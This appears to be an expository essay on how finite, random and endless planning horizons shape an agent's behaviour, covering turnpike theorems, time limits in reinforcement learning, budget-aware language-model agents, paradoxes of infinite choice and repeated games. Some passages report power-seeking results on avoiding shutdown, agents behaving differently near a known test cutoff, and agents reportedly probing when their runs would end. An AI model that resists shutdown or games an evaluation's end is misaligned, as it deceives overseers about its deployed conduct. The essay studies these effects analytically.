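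A discount factor can also stand for the chance that the run continues, so the same calculation covers a random end. Replacing an uncertain end with its average can give the wrong answer. With a continuation probability of 0.8, the mean length is five steps. If exactly five steps are left, the machine should not upgrade, since it would earn 4 instead of 5. If five is only the average, it should upgrade. It has a 51.2% chance of outlasting the installation, after which it would run for another five steps on average at 2 each, so upgrading earns an average of 5.12, compared with 5 for not upgrading.

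The upgrade is a simple example of giving something up now for a better position later, which makes more sense the further ahead an agent looks. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, for most ways of assigning rewards, the best policies of far-sighted agents tend to keep more options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. The theorems concern perfectly optimal policies in fully known environments, and "most" refers to rearrangements of the rewards, so the theorems alone don't predict what a trained agent will do.

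### The turnpike theorem

The early steps of a plan made for a long fixed run also suit an endless one. This result is called a turnpike theorem, a name that comes from economics. Kolokoltsov and Yang (2012), in *The turnpike theorems for Markov games*, trace the idea to a model of economic growth by Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow. The best path for an economy over a long period resembles a long car journey in which the driver gets onto the turnpike, stays on it for most of the way, and leaves it near the destination.

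Shapiro proved a version for decision problems in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*. It applies to discounted Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, in which the current state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Each such problem has a number K such that, when more than K steps are left, every best action is also a best action in the endless problem.

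The proof in *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) is short. In the endless problem, each action that isn't best falls short of the best one by some amount. Because there are finitely many states and actions, the smallest shortfall, Δ, is greater than zero. As a finite run gets longer, its values approach those of the endless run. Once they all differ from those values by less than Δ/2, the errors are too small to make an inferior action look best.

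This helps anyone who tests an agent that knows when the test will end. If K is 6 and the agent is optimal, its actions in the first 994 steps of a 1,000-step test would also be best in endless operation, but its actions in the last six may not be. However, the developer needs to know K, which can be large.

In the upgrade example, K depends on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Shortest fixed run in which upgrading first is best |
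|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7 steps |
| 0.9 | 8 steps |
| 0.8 | 17 steps |
| 0.794 | 30 steps |
| 0.79 | none |

The critical length K grows without limit as the discount factor falls towards the point where the machine is indifferent. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that this is typical. Apart from some exceptional problems, K is finite for any given discount factor but goes to infinity as the discount factor approaches certain values.

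K also depends on how close the best action is in value to the next-best one. Feinberg and Huang (2013), in *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming*, construct a choice between a lump sum now and an income of 1 per step starting at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the endless income is worth 9. If the lump sum is one part in a thousand smaller than that, their formula makes it the better choice in every run of up to 66 steps. If it is one part in a million smaller, it remains better up to 132 steps. K grows without limit as the gap shrinks. A K that is long for this reason matters less than its length suggests, because the wrong choice loses only a thousandth or a millionth of the discounted total.

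When two actions tie in the endless problem, the theorem no longer determines which to take. At a discount factor of exactly $2^{-1/3}$, about 0.7937, upgrading and never upgrading are worth the same over an endless run. In every finite run, however long, never upgrading is strictly better, because the upgraded machine loses more when the run is cut off. Piunovskiy warns that, with ties, an action that is best for the endless run may not be best at the start of any finite run.

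Without discounting, total reward usually grows without limit as the number of steps increases. The best action may still stop changing, because it depends on how much better one state is than another, which *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes* calls relative value. For example, with k steps left, and k at least 6, an upgraded machine will earn 2k and the old one 2k − 6, so the difference stays at 6 as the totals grow.

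Piunovskiy proves an undiscounted turnpike theorem for problems in which the value of one extra step becomes the same in every state. The early decisions in a long run must then maximise average reward. If this condition fails, the best first action may never settle as the run gets longer. Suppose a machine must choose once between a schedule that gives rewards of 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and one that gives 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. The first has the higher total after any odd number of steps, and the second after any even number.

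### Choosing a horizon when nobody knows the lifetime

The horizon is hard to choose for universal agents such as AIXI. These agents are meant to do well in any computable environment, so no particular task sets the time scale. A fixed lifetime is the simplest option, but Hutter points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that people usually don't know the lifetime beforehand, because how long they are willing to run an agent depends on how good its outputs are.

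A constant discount factor γ removes the end date but introduces a time scale of 1/(1 − γ) steps. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the example of an agent with a factor of 0.95, which will not plan much more than 20 steps ahead. Looking 5 moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and any horizon is too short for some task.

A third option is to let the agent look further ahead as it gets older. For example, the reward at step t could have weight 1/t². Hutter compares this kind of discounting to the way people aged k years seldom plan more than about k years ahead. Under these weights, the machine in our example works for seven steps and starts its upgrade at the eighth. Delaying the upgrade from step t to step t + 1 gains 1/t² and loses 2/(t + 3)², and the gain is larger than the loss only up to t = 7.

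The weights here depend on the machine's age. If they depended on delay instead, the current step would always have weight 1, the next 1/4, the one after 1/9, and so on. The machine would then do the same calculation at every step. Each time, it would plan to work for seven more steps and then upgrade, so it would never start the upgrade.

An agent is time-inconsistent if its plan changes simply because time has passed. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) mention people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. They prove that discounting is time-consistent exactly when the weights an agent uses at any age are proportional to the weights it gave the same future steps at the start. A fixed lifetime meets this condition, and so do weights based on age. Weights that depend only on delay meet it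 only if they shrink by a constant factor at every step. Planning over a moving window of fixed length fails it and can lead an agent to put things off for ever.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports both effects in simulation. An agent whose horizon grew with age changed its timing for collecting distant rewards, and an agent with hyperbolic discounting, a delay-based kind similar to the one that stalled the machine, procrastinated. Lattimore and Hutter also bound the loss from inconsistency by how much the weights change from one step to the next. Small departures from consistency are therefore fairly harmless, and rounding errors in a constant discount factor will not make an agent procrastinate for ever.

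### Training with a time limit

Developers rarely compute a best policy. They often use reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things out and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Training usually consists of many short runs, even if the developer wants an agent that can run indefinitely. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) showed that how training handles the cutoff at the end of each run can determine which of the two problems the agent learns to solve.

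In one simple task with a real time limit, an agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns 1 but lands it in a trap where it loses 1 at every later step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent can learn this if it sees how much time is left. Otherwise, the best feasible policy is never to jump.

Another task puts a car nine places from its exit in a slow queue. Waiting moves it forward with probability 50%. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 80%, but has a 10% chance of a crash. Suppose the car is one place from the exit, and stays where it is if overtaking neither succeeds nor causes a crash. With one step left, it should overtake. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if the queue hasn't moved. This succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking straight away and trying again if needed. Pardo and colleagues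 found that an agent with a clock learned to adjust its risk-taking in this way, so it could look more cautious in a test with plenty of time than it would be near a deadline.

In one example, a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. When its inputs included the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before a 300-step cutoff. It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued, so this behaviour is excellent for a 300-step race but useless for a robot that has to keep going.

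Pardo and colleagues proposed partial-episode bootstrapping for tasks with no real end. Many training methods estimate the future reward that can be expected from each state. After each step, they move the previous state's estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the new state. If the task has ended, the target is the reward alone, because no further reward is possible. It is a mistake to do the same after a timeout. Partial-episode bootstrapping treats a timeout as an interruption and keeps the new state's discounted estimate in the target.

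In our example, with a discount factor of 0.99, an upgraded machine is worth 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200. At the last step before a timeout, the target is 2 if the timeout counts as an end, and 2 + 0.99 × 200 = 200 if it counts as an interruption. If timeouts count as ends, a machine trained in five-step runs would learn that upgrades aren't worthwhile.

With this change, the hopping robot learned from runs of only 200 steps to hop for at least a million. The conditions were favourable, since a robot that hops steadily keeps returning to much the same states. Pardo and colleagues note that the method needs reliable predictions, and that short runs from a fixed start may not reach every state that matters. An email agent whose history keeps growing may well face situations very different from any in its training runs.

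Standard software now makes this distinction. Gymnasium, a widely used interface between learning agents and simulated environments, reports separately whether a run has "terminated" or been "truncated". Older versions of its predecessor used a single signal for both. The training rule in Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* leaves out the value of future rewards only after a termination. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* makes an exception for tasks with a genuine fixed horizon that the agent knows about.

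### Language-model agents with a clock or a budget

A language-model agent that is told how much time it has may not act on the information. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, told agents at every turn their total and remaining budget of steps, tokens or calls to other software. Given 36 steps for everyday digital tasks, two small Qwen3.5 models finished successfully within budget only 37% and 19% of the time. Further training that rewarded only success helped somewhat, but the agents still often exceeded their budgets.

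Training that penalised exceeding the step budget worked much better. The larger model learned to make about 1.9 software calls per step on a budget of 10 steps, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 on a budget of 32. The model trained on success alone made about one call per step whatever its budget. The adjustment also carried over to budgets not used in training and to a new set of tasks, though no method made the agents comply with the budget every time.

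Lamb and colleagues also compared stopping each training run at the budget with letting it continue but giving it no reward. Letting it continue usually led to more success within budget, apparently because the agent could learn from the steps it should not have taken. Developers of leading models also use penalties. Kimi K3's training gives a reward of −1 to any run that exceeds its budget, while other developers make the penalty grow with the cost.

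*Engagement Process* (2026) reports a similar gap in mathematical reasoning. When asked to use at most 1,000 tokens, a model trained only for correctness solved 78.6% of problems, but only 28.4% within the limit. Training that rewarded only correct answers within the limit raised the second figure to 73.3%. General ability does not guarantee good judgement of the remaining budget either. Across five leading agents, *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only about 0.35 between the two.

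The newest models differ widely in how closely they keep to a requested working time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, its GPT-5.6 Sol in 39%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in 4%. When asked to spend 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable only about twice as long. Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, except on open-ended work, where the requested time had more effect.

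In 14 of the 158 classifiable Astra runs, the agent appeared to finish its work and then explicitly slept until the time was up. This is a mild end-of-run effect. The experiment tested instruction following, so it can't show whether agents take more risks as a deadline approaches.

It does show that some agents can now follow a clock closely, so it is harder to assume that a test's cutoff doesn't affect them. Some agents may also try to discover a hidden cutoff. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that used an external "heartbeat" to try to find out when their runs would end. These agents are believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs.

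## When does reasoning from longer and longer runs to an endless one fail?

When future rewards are discounted and there are finitely many states and actions, the early steps of an optimal plan for a long enough run are also optimal for an endless one, by the turnpike theorem. Without those conditions, the optimal plans for longer and longer runs can approach the worst available policy.

### A prize that grows with waiting

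Suppose an agent can collect a prize once, at any step it likes, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/t at step t, so it is worth 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. In a run of T steps, the best plan is to wait until step T. As T grows, these plans approach the policy of waiting at every step. An agent that follows this policy in an endless run never collects the prize and earns 0, even though the earnings from the finite plans approach 1.

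The endless run has no best policy, because collecting one step later always earns a little more. But nearly optimal policies are easy to find. An agent that collects at step 100 comes within 0.01 of the most any policy could earn, both in an endless run and in every run of at least 100 steps. The failure comes from finding the exact best plan for each run length and then taking the limit of those plans.

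Planning over a moving window doesn't help. Suppose the agent always considers the current step and the next nine. At step 1, the best plan is to collect at step 10. By step 10, the window reaches step 19, where the prize is worth 0.947 instead of 0.9, so the agent waits again. The best plan is always to collect at the last step of the window, which moves forward as the agent does, so an agent with any window longer than one step never collects.

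With a discount factor of 0.9, collecting at step t is worth 0.9^t × (1 − 1/t) at the outset. This value is 0.486 at step 3, 0.492 at step 4 and 0.472 at step 5, and it keeps falling from there. Collecting at step 4 is therefore the best plan in every run of at least four steps, so it is also the limit of these plans, and it is best in the endless run too. Even a window of two steps is now enough. At step 3 the prize is worth 0.667 now or 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 a step later, so the agent waits. At step 4 it is worth 0.75 now or 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a step later, so the agent collects.

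### Continuity at infinity

Discounting fixes the problem because it makes the distant future matter less and less. Game theorists call the general condition continuity at infinity. *Infinite Horizon Extensive Form Games, Coalgebraically* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) defines it to mean that, for every ε > 0, there is an n such that any two runs that agree for the first n steps have total values within ε of each other. With a discount factor of 0.9, two runs in which the agent waits for the first 50 steps differ in value by less than 0.005. Without discounting, they can differ by almost 1, however long the agent has waited, because it may collect the prize in one run and never in the other.

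It takes only a few lines to show why this condition makes limits safe. Let V(π) be the value of policy π in the endless run and V_T(π) its value if the run stops after T steps and earns nothing more. Let π_T be the best policy for T steps, and suppose these policies approach a limit π. For any margin ε, continuity at infinity makes the difference between V and V_T at most ε once T is large enough. Any rival policy ρ then satisfies

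$$V(\rho)\le V_T(\rho)+\varepsilon\le V_T(\pi_T)+\varepsilon\le V(\pi_T)+2\varepsilon\le V(\pi)+3\varepsilon.$$

The last inequality holds because, for large T, π_T and π agree for as many early steps as the condition requires. Since ε can be as small as we like, no rival policy has a higher value than π. The last inequality fails in the undiscounted prize example because V(π_T) is nearly 1 and V(π) is 0.

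Continuity at infinity also makes it possible to check a policy one step at a time. Capucci and colleagues prove that in games with this continuity, if no player can gain by changing a single action in any situation, no player can gain by changing many. This is called the one-shot deviation principle. Without continuity, it can fail even for one agent. Suppose an email agent earns 1 if it never makes an unapproved deletion in an endless run and 0 otherwise, and its policy makes one at every step. Correcting any one step, or any thousand, gains nothing because the other deletions remain, while correcting every step gains 1.

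### Distant gains and distant losses

Continuity at infinity treats gains and losses alike, but only distant gains give an agent a reason to wait. *Conditions for Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Schäl, 1975) uses a one-sided condition that limits only gains. The most that an agent can expect to earn between step m and any later step must shrink to zero as m grows. Discounted problems with bounded rewards meet this condition, and so does any problem with no positive rewards, even without discounting. The delayed prize fails it because the agent can still collect almost 1, however late it is.

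Schäl also requires the set of available actions to be compact (roughly, bounded and including its own limits) and rewards and transition probabilities to vary suitably with the action. These requirements hold when each state has finitely many actions. Under Schäl's conditions, the best value for T steps converges to the best value for the endless run as T grows. Any action that is best in arbitrarily long runs is also best in the endless one, and an agent that always takes such actions follows a best policy.

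This kind of reasoning suits safety properties much better than liveness properties. If the email agent loses 1 at its first unapproved deletion and otherwise earns 0, its rewards are never positive, so working out how to minimise the chance of a deletion over longer and longer runs leads to a policy that minimises it over the endless run. If the agent instead earns 1 for sending a summary at some point, the limit may be a policy that never sends one.

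Even with losses, the reasoning can fail when there are infinitely many options. In a version of Schäl's counterexample, an agent starts by choosing a number from 0 to 2. Any number from 1 upwards brings a loss of 1. A positive number a below 1 brings a loss of 2 at step 1/a, rounded up. Zero brings a loss of 2 immediately. In a run of T steps, the agent can avoid any loss by choosing a positive number below 1/T, because the loss would arrive after the run ends. As T grows, these choices shrink towards zero, which is one of the worst choices in the endless run. An agent with finitely many options at each step can delay a loss indefinitely only by repeatedly renewing the delay, and if it can do that for ever, it never incurs the loss.

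The limit of finite-horizon solutions can also be right for the endless problem when undiscounted rewards have no finite total. Cai and Nitta (2008), in *Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems*, study an economy that divides each period's output between consumption and investment. If output is the cube root of capital and there is no discounting, their formula gives an optimal investment share of zero in the last period, 25% of output in the period before, and 30.8% and 32.5% in the two periods before that. The share approaches one third further from the end, and investing a third of output in every period is optimal for the endless economy.

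Their test of optimality compares the running totals of two plans over longer and longer periods, and lets each plan consume all its remaining capital at the cut-off. This makes sense for an economy that could consume its stocks at short notice. But in the delayed prize problem, the test would credit the agent that waits for ever with 1 − 1/T at every cut-off T, even though that agent never collects anything.

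### Limits of long-run averages

The long-run average is as far from continuity at infinity as a criterion can be, since the first n steps have no effect on it for any n. Xia, Guo and Cao (2020) discuss a textbook example in *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes*. It works like the delayed prize, but with an income instead of a single payment. An agent starts at level 1. At level i, it can either stay and earn 1 − 1/i per step, or climb to level i + 1, which takes one step and earns nothing.

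In a run of 100 steps, the best plan is to climb to level 10 and stay there, which earns 81.9. In a run of 10,000 steps, it is to climb to level 100 and stay there, which earns about 9,802. As runs get longer, the best average per step approaches 1, but the best plans approach a policy of always climbing, which earns 0.

Here a best policy for the endless run exists. An agent can stay at level i for i steps before climbing to the next. Climbing takes up a shrinking share of its time, so its average reward approaches 1. To follow this policy, the agent has to keep track of how long it has been at its current level. If its choice depends only on the level, its average reward is either 0 or 1 − 1/i for some i.

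Xia and colleagues prove that a rule that depends only on the current state can attain the best average if the set of such rules is compact and the average varies continuously with the rule. In the example, the average jumps from nearly 1 to 0 at the rule "always climb". If staying at level i instead incurred a penalty of 1/i per step, the average would not jump, and always climbing would be the best rule.

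### Averages and weak discounting

People often use a discount factor γ close to 1 as a stand-in for the long-run average. They multiply the discounted total by 1 − γ to make the two comparable, so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. For any fixed sequence of bounded rewards, the average over the first n steps converges as n grows exactly when the scaled discounted total converges as γ approaches 1, and both have the same limit. Renault's *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* uses this classical theorem of Hardy and Littlewood. Results of this type are called Tauberian theorems.

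When an agent chooses its actions, the best plan can change with n and with γ, and the two limits can differ. Suppose a machine can charge its battery only before it starts work. Each step of charging earns nothing and allows one step of work, which earns 1.

- In a run of T steps, the best plan is to charge for half the run and then work, which gives an average of 1/2.
- With discounting, charging for k steps has a scaled value of γ^k − γ^(2k). This is never more than 1/4, which the machine gets by charging until γ^k is one half. With a discount factor of 0.99, that takes about 69 steps.
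- In an endless run, every charging time gives a long-run average of 0, because the battery eventually runs out.

The machine follows the pattern of an example by Lehrer and Sorin, which *Asymptotic properties of optimal trajectories in dynamic programming* (2010) describes. The best plan in that example also earns nothing in the first half of the run, so the machine would have earned nothing if someone stopped it halfway.

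*A uniform tauberian theorem in dynamic programming* (Lehrer and Sorin, 1992) gives the condition that rules out such a disagreement. It proves that if the best averages converge uniformly, meaning at a common rate from all starting states, then the best scaled discounted values also converge uniformly to the same limits, and the converse holds too. The battery machine's averages have no common rate. If it starts work with a million steps of charge, its average stays at 1 for a million steps before falling toward its limit of 0, and more charge delays the fall further. If there are only finitely many states, a common rate always exists, because the others converge at least as fast as the slowest.

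### One policy for every long run

Even if the best averages converge, an agent may need to know the length of the run to achieve them. Renault distinguishes long runs of known length from long runs of unknown length. A problem has a *uniform value* if, for every margin, a single policy comes within that margin of the best average in every sufficiently long run. Someone who leaves an agent running without knowing when they will stop it needs this property. The battery machine has no uniform value, since its average falls to zero whatever the charging time.

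In 1987 the game theorist Jean-François Mertens asked whether uniform convergence guarantees a uniform value. Renault reports that Monderer and Sorin (1993) and Lehrer and Monderer (1994) showed that it does not.

Renault gives an example that looks well behaved. An agent chooses a speed once, and an object then moves at that speed from 0 to 1, where it stops. The agent earns 1 per step while the object is in the middle third. If the agent knows the length of the run, it can choose a speed that brings the object to the two-thirds mark at the last step, so its average reward is about 1/2. In an endless run, the object spends only a finite number of steps in the middle third at any speed above zero, and never gets there at speed zero, so the long-run average is always 0.

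The problem is that two almost equal speeds eventually put the object in very different places. Renault proves that a uniform value exists if finitely many states approximate all the others, rewards vary smoothly, and the agent can always keep two runs at least as close together as they started. He builds the policy out of blocks. Each block has to give a good average wherever the run might stop within its main part, and leave the agent in a good position for the next block. He also proves that every decision process with finitely many states has a uniform value if the agent can randomise, even if it sees its state only imperfectly.

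### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. The machine from the previous section should upgrade at once whenever the discount factor is above about 0.794, so upgrading at once is Blackwell optimal. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. If a policy depends only on the current state, its value is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor. Two different functions of this kind cross only finitely many times, so after the last crossing one policy stays best. The delayed prize has infinitely many states and no Blackwell-optimal policy, because the best step at which to collect grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, from 4 at 0.9 to 32 at 0.999 and beyond.

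Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, show that Blackwell optimality can also fail with finitely many states and actions if the transition probabilities are uncertain. They study robust decision processes, in which an adversary chooses these probabilities from a given set and we judge each policy by its worst case.

Their example starts in a state with reward 0. From there the agent can move to one of two permanent states, a harmless one with reward 0 per step and a bad one with reward −1 per step. The adversary chooses the probability α of leaving the first state at each step, but a departure can lead to the bad state with probability at most 1 − α. A higher α therefore brings the loss sooner but makes it less likely. The worst α is about 9% with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 1% with 0.9999. As the discount factor approaches 1, the worst case keeps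 moving along the boundary of the permitted set.

Grand-Clément and colleagues then give the agent two actions, with slightly different permitted sets whose edges cross infinitely often. Each time the worst case passes a crossing, the other action becomes the better one. The best action changes again above any threshold we choose, so no policy is Blackwell optimal.

This failure is mild. If the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, some simple policy comes within any given margin of the best scaled value for all discount factors close enough to 1, and it also has the best worst-case average. Blackwell-optimal policies usually do exist for the sets that people use in practice. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) similarly proves that a single policy comes within any given margin of the best worst-case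 average in every long enough finite run.

Failures can be much worse when one choice by the adversary affects several actions. Grand-Clément and colleagues adapt a game called the Big Match. The adversary fixes a number p between 0 and 1. At each step the agent can continue, which gives an average reward of p, or stop, which permanently sets its reward to 1 with probability 1 − p and to 0 otherwise.

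With discount factor γ, a best policy is to stop with probability 1 − γ at each step. This guarantees a scaled value of about one half when γ is close to 1. But however close γ is to 1, an agent following this policy over an endless run is certain to stop eventually, so its long-run average is 0 if p is 1. A better policy for the average is to flip a fair coin once to decide whether to stop at the first step or never. It earns (1 − p)/2 + p/2 = 1/2, whatever p is.

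Averages are also sensitive to tiny probabilities. Wang and Atia give the example of a state that gives a reward of 0 and leads, with probability ε at each step, to a permanent state that gives a reward of 1. The long-run average is 1 for every ε above zero, and 0 if ε is zero.

### Satan's Apple

Philosophers have found similar problems in sequences of choices that each look rational. One is Satan's Apple, described in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and lets Eve decide whether to take each one. She can take any finite number without harm, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden. She likes apple but cares far more about staying. She can fit all her choices into a minute by making the first in 30 seconds and each later one in half the time of the one before.

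Suppose slice n is worth 1/2^n to Eve, and being expelled for taking infinitely many slices is worth −1,000. Taking slice n makes her better off by 1/2^n whatever she does about the others, because one slice can't turn a finite number of slices into an infinite one. So she takes every slice and ends up with −999. If she had stopped after 20 slices, she would have been within one millionth of the most she could get.

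If Eve is offered any finite number of slices, she should take them all. If she is offered infinitely many, there is no best number to stop at. Her plans improve as she takes more slices, but their limit, taking every slice, is a disaster. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls this a discontinuity at infinity. The requirement that Eve eventually stop for good is a liveness property.

Arntzenius and colleagues defend the reasoning behind each choice. If Eve can bind herself in advance, she should commit to stopping after some large number of slices. If she can't, they argue, the outcome doesn't count against a decision rule that leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. They similarly conclude that a person who accepts infinitely many bets that together guarantee a loss need not be irrational, so such bets can't prove that probabilities must be countably additive.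 This removes one possible argument for the axiom behind the extension theorems.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replies that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests that we reject it. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* points out that Eve's situation is much like having circular preferences. None of her preferences looks defective by itself, but she would pay to exchange all the slices for just the first ten. She would then accept the eleventh, the twelfth and so on, since each is an improvement, until she had all the slices again and had lost her payment.

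The dispute matters most for agents that decide afresh at every step. A designer who chooses a whole policy in advance can choose "take 20 slices and stop". This is a form of binding, and it works only if the agent doesn't reconsider.

### The procrastination paradox

The agents so far had an incentive to keep going, because a later prize or another slice was worth a little more. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, an agent can wait forever without any such incentive. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied the paradox in their work on agents that build or become their own successors.

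An agent wants someone to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave it to its successor, which may be the same agent at the next step. It leaves the button alone if it can prove that someone will press it later.

The agent reasons that its successor has the same goal and follows the same rules. The successor will therefore either press the button or have a proof that a later successor will. The agent trusts that proof, because it would accept the same proof itself. It concludes that a successor will press the button, so it doesn't need to. Every successor reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses the button.

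If the run has a known last step, the last agent has no successor and must press the button, so earlier agents can safely leave it unpressed. These plans succeed for every finite length, but in the limit of longer and longer runs, no agent ever presses the button.

One reply is that no consistent agent can trust its successors in this way. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system capable of basic arithmetic can prove "if this system proves statement S, then S is true", it can also prove S. A system that trusted all of its own proofs could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So a consistent agent can't use the faulty reasoning, but it also loses a natural way to justify relying on its future self.

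A common repair is for each agent to trust only successors with weaker proof systems. If the strength of the system falls by one at every handover, an agent that starts with strength 1,000 can make only 1,000 handovers. An agent with strength zero can't rely on a successor's proof, so it must press the button. This is a serious limitation if the agent is supposed to run indefinitely.

Discounting removes the agent's reason to wait. If pressing the button at step t is worth 0.99^t, pressing it now is worth more than pressing it later, so the agent presses it now. Discounting does not settle when the agent should trust a successor.

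Trusting a successor causes less trouble when the goal is a safety property, such as no agent ever pressing a forbidden button. If each agent refrains from pressing it and hands over to a successor that follows the same rule, then by induction no agent ever presses it. If the goal is instead that some agent eventually presses the button, the agents can keep handing over forever without anyone pressing it.

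### The assumption behind each failure

| Example | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|
| Delayed prize | The gains still available become negligible after enough steps |
| Postponed bill | A small change in the choice can't suddenly make the outcome much worse |
| Climbing levels | The long-run average varies continuously with the policy |
| Battery machine | The best averages converge at a common rate from all starting states |
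| Choice of speed | The agent can keep runs that start close together close afterwards |
| Robust process with no Blackwell-optimal policy | The best action changes only finitely many times as the discount factor approaches 1 |
| Satan's Apple | Total value is continuous at infinity |
| Procrastination paradox | Each chain of trust ends with an agent that acts |

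## How does a known end change behaviour between agents?

For a single agent with discounted, bounded rewards, if the best plans for increasingly long runs approach some plan, that plan is also best for the endless run. When two agents interact repeatedly, the plans that their rational finite-run plans approach are still rational for the endless run, but much better rational plans may exist. If both agents know which round is the last, they may have no reason to cooperate in any round, however many there are, whereas with no fixed end they can have good reason to cooperate throughout.

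### The prisoner's dilemma

In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. For example, the agents might trade every week on behalf of two companies, and each could deliver what it promised or something worse. In a single round, defecting earns an agent 2 more if the other cooperates and 1 more if the other defects, so it is always the better choice, even though both agents earn more when both cooperate than when both defect.

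An equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, this condition must hold after every possible history, which rules out threats an agent would not want to carry out.

Suppose both agents know they will play exactly 10 rounds. In round 10 there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. In round 9 they know nothing they do will change round 10, so they defect then too, and backward induction extends this to round 1. Each agent earns 10 instead of the 30 it would have earned if both had always cooperated. The same argument works for a million rounds, and defecting in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

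Now suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ. Both agents follow a policy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for ever. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 3 per round for as long as the game lasts. An agent that defects earns 5 once and 1 per round afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

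which holds when δ is at least 1/2. The threat is credible because defecting is the best reply to an agent that will always defect.

With δ equal to 1/2, the game lasts two rounds on average. So two agents can have good reason to cooperate in a game that will probably end within a few rounds, but none in a game they know will last exactly a million rounds.

The limit of the finite solutions is permanent defection, which is also an equilibrium of the open-ended game. The limit is therefore a valid solution here, unlike in the case of the agent that waited forever to collect its prize, but it leaves out all the cooperative equilibria. The turnpike theorem doesn't help, because agents that reason backwards defect in round 1 however long the announced game is, even if the same agents might sustain cooperation in an open-ended one.

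### When an open end is not enough

A random end supports cooperation only if the game has no known maximum length. Suppose a game continues with probability 0.99 after each round but must stop after round 1,000. Only about 1 game in 23,000 would reach round 1,000, but both agents would defect in that round, and therefore in round 999, and so on back to the start.

Agents may have no reason to cooperate even in a game with no maximum length. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example in which mutual cooperation earns each player 2, mutual defection earns 0, and a lone defector earns x while the other player loses 3. The probability of continuing starts close to 1 and falls towards 1/2. Late in the game, steady cooperation is worth only slightly more than 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4. If x is 5, defecting earns more, so cooperation breaks down late in the game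 and then, by backward reasoning, in every earlier round. If x is 4, cooperation can last. Whether cooperation can last therefore depends on the payoffs and on the chance of continuing much later in the game.

### Near-equilibria

Backward induction assumes that agents take every available gain, however small. Suppose two agents follow grim trigger in a game of exactly T rounds. Either can gain at most 2 by deviating, which it does by defecting in the last round. Defecting one round earlier gains 2 but then loses 2 through punishment, and defecting before that is worse. An agent that cooperates to the end therefore gives up at most 2/T per round, which is 0.2 in a 10-round game and 0.002 in a 1,000-round game.

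A pair of policies is a near-equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, if neither agent can gain more than ε by changing its own policy. The economist Roy Radner used this idea in 1980 to show how firms could collude in a market with a long but finite life.

Fudenberg and Levine (2008) prove a general version of this in *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games*, a reprint of a 1983 paper. The subgame-perfect equilibria of an endless game are limits of subgame-perfect ε-equilibria of the game cut off after T rounds, as T grows and ε shrinks to zero. The theorem assumes continuity at infinity, meaning that the distant future makes little difference to total value.

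To see why, suppose cutting off the game at round T changes the value of any history by at most η. An agent that couldn't gain by deviating in the endless game can then gain at most 2η in the shorter one. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, defecting in the last of 50 rounds adds only 2 × 0.9^49, or about 0.011, to the value of the game at the start. For the converse, suppose the near-equilibria of longer and longer games approach some pair of policies as ε shrinks to zero. Applying the chain of inequalities from the single-agent case to each agent in turn shows that neither can gain by deviating from this pair in the endless game.

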